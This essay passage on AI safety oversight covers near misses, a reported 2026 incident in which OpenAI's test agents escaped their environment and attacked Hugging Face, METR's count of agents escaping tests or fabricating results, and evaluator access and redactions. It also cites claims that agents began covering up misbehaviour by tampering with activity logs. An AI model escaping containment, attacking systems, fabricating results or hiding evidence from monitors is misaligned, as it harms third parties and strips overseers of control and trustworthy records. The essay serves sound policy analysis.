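The evidence that near misses predict accidents is mixed. Some accidents closely repeat earlier near misses. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. Eighteen months later, nearly the same sequence of events at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half of the reactor's core.

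Counts of near misses are less useful for prediction. *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) found that established American airlines with more non-fatal incidents between 1990 and 1996 did not have higher passenger death rates, and the correlation was, if anything, slightly negative. However, there were so few fatal crashes that the comparison could have missed a real link, and careful airlines may report more incidents.

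Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied whether airlines learned from near misses. In American data from 1990 to 2007, airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but did not improve after those without clear signs of danger.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform stores and shares AI models. The attack harmed Hugging Face, and IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* urges policymakers to treat it as a warning shot. It adds that, according to media reports, OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to incidents like this one.

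*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) discusses the two technical reports that OpenAI published on the attack. OpenAI also let in outside researchers. Platformer reports that two from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days on the case and published 91 pages. OpenAI did not have to allow any of this, and California's duty to report critical incidents did not cover the attack.

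Six days is short for an accident inquiry. Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had said openly that it would answer specific questions and not investigate every root cause. METR wants to go deeper in future. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

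The 44 incidents are a minimum, and a rise could reflect better searching. Unlike in aviation, the system that caused a near miss may also be able to tamper with the evidence. METR argued in October 2026 that AI agents were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their other critical security systems. Without that protection, a falling count of near misses might mean only that the agents had become better at hiding them.

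METR (2026) disclosed two security near misses of its own. Attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believed that the attackers had reached no sensitive information, but it still spent more on security. Other evaluators also hold confidential material, so they can learn from the account.

### Reviewing a written safety argument

Regulators in high-risk industries often require a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. An outsider can then look for gaps in the reasoning before any accident reveals them. Anthropic publishes something similar in its Risk Reports. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page August 2026 edition covers three kinds of catastrophe: misaligned behaviour by models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI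 research, and chemical and biological weapons.

METR has reviewed several of these reports. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, Anthropic's written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. In its review of the automated research section of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably have led it to reject the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research in key areas. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about their use of AI and offer them more precise answers to choose from.

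A pass-or-fail review would have hidden the weakness in the argument, and the same is true of the August edition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Regulators should therefore ask reviewers for separate judgements on the conclusion, the evidence and any threshold the company has set.

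### Who can publish and who can redact

The value of such reviews depends on what outsiders may see and publish. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of the model's capacity for long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. These tests examine a model shortly before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies provided their most capable internal models and private data on how they used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of when companies release models.

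The newest arrangements put evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors.

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Who publishes | What the company controls |
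|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report, early 2026 | Each company's best internal models, and its use and monitoring of AI | METR | Approves any non-public information that appears |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR | Can require redactions in set categories, but can't veto publication |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | A scope agreed with each organisation | Each organisation | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

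*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic decides what falls within the "set categories" it may redact, so its power to redact is wider than that phrase suggests. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

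An assessment METR published in November 2026 shows how these terms work in practice. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because models might improve faster than anyone can test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

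Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

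A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote to the committee's chair, refusing to provide the full report but accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. METR's right to disclose that redactions took place still matters, because without it the committee might not have known what to ask for.

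Who pays the evaluator also matters. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from inside. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't yet exist. The Gujarat auditors are a reason to take that preference seriously, since the plants they audited had chosen and paid them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet govern what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

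Government testers don't depend on a company's fees, and the UK AI Security Institute publishes results under its own name. In December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access. The test therefore measured what the models can do, and finding out whether the safeguards would stop them would need a separate test.

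Government testing can also be more secretive than private testing. The US government has a voluntary framework for examining the most advanced models before release, but The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to disclose information about it. According to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office, six House members from both parties proposed a middle course, a bill requiring security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

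### The risk of paper safety

Critics object that companies can produce this kind of evidence without becoming safer. For example, in September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years and left about 40% of the listed hazards open. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

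Cotra raises a more basic objection, that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could check, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own policy, but this is little evidence of safety if nobody knows whether the policy works. Cotra still thinks outside auditors are valuable, but she worries that people are discussing how to verify safety before agreeing on what evidence would show it.

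Unannounced checks and published failures only partly answer Cotra's objection, but they make it much harder to pass off paperwork as safety. The airport screeners had procedures, training and a growing tally of guns found, yet 70 undercover tests showed how little these achieved against a determined attacker. METR's attacks on the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI similarly found faults that a description of the monitors would probably have left out. The companies had agreed to these exercises, though, so they were not surprise inspections.

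An evaluator with employee-like access could run surprise drills. For example, a harmless program could imitate an agent copying files out of the company, and the evaluator could record whether the staff who watch for such behaviour noticed and how long they took. The reasoning behind the rule of three applies here too, so if staff caught all ten drills, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A missed drill would be more informative, provided the company let the evaluator publish it, because it would expose a specific fault before a real agent could exploit it.
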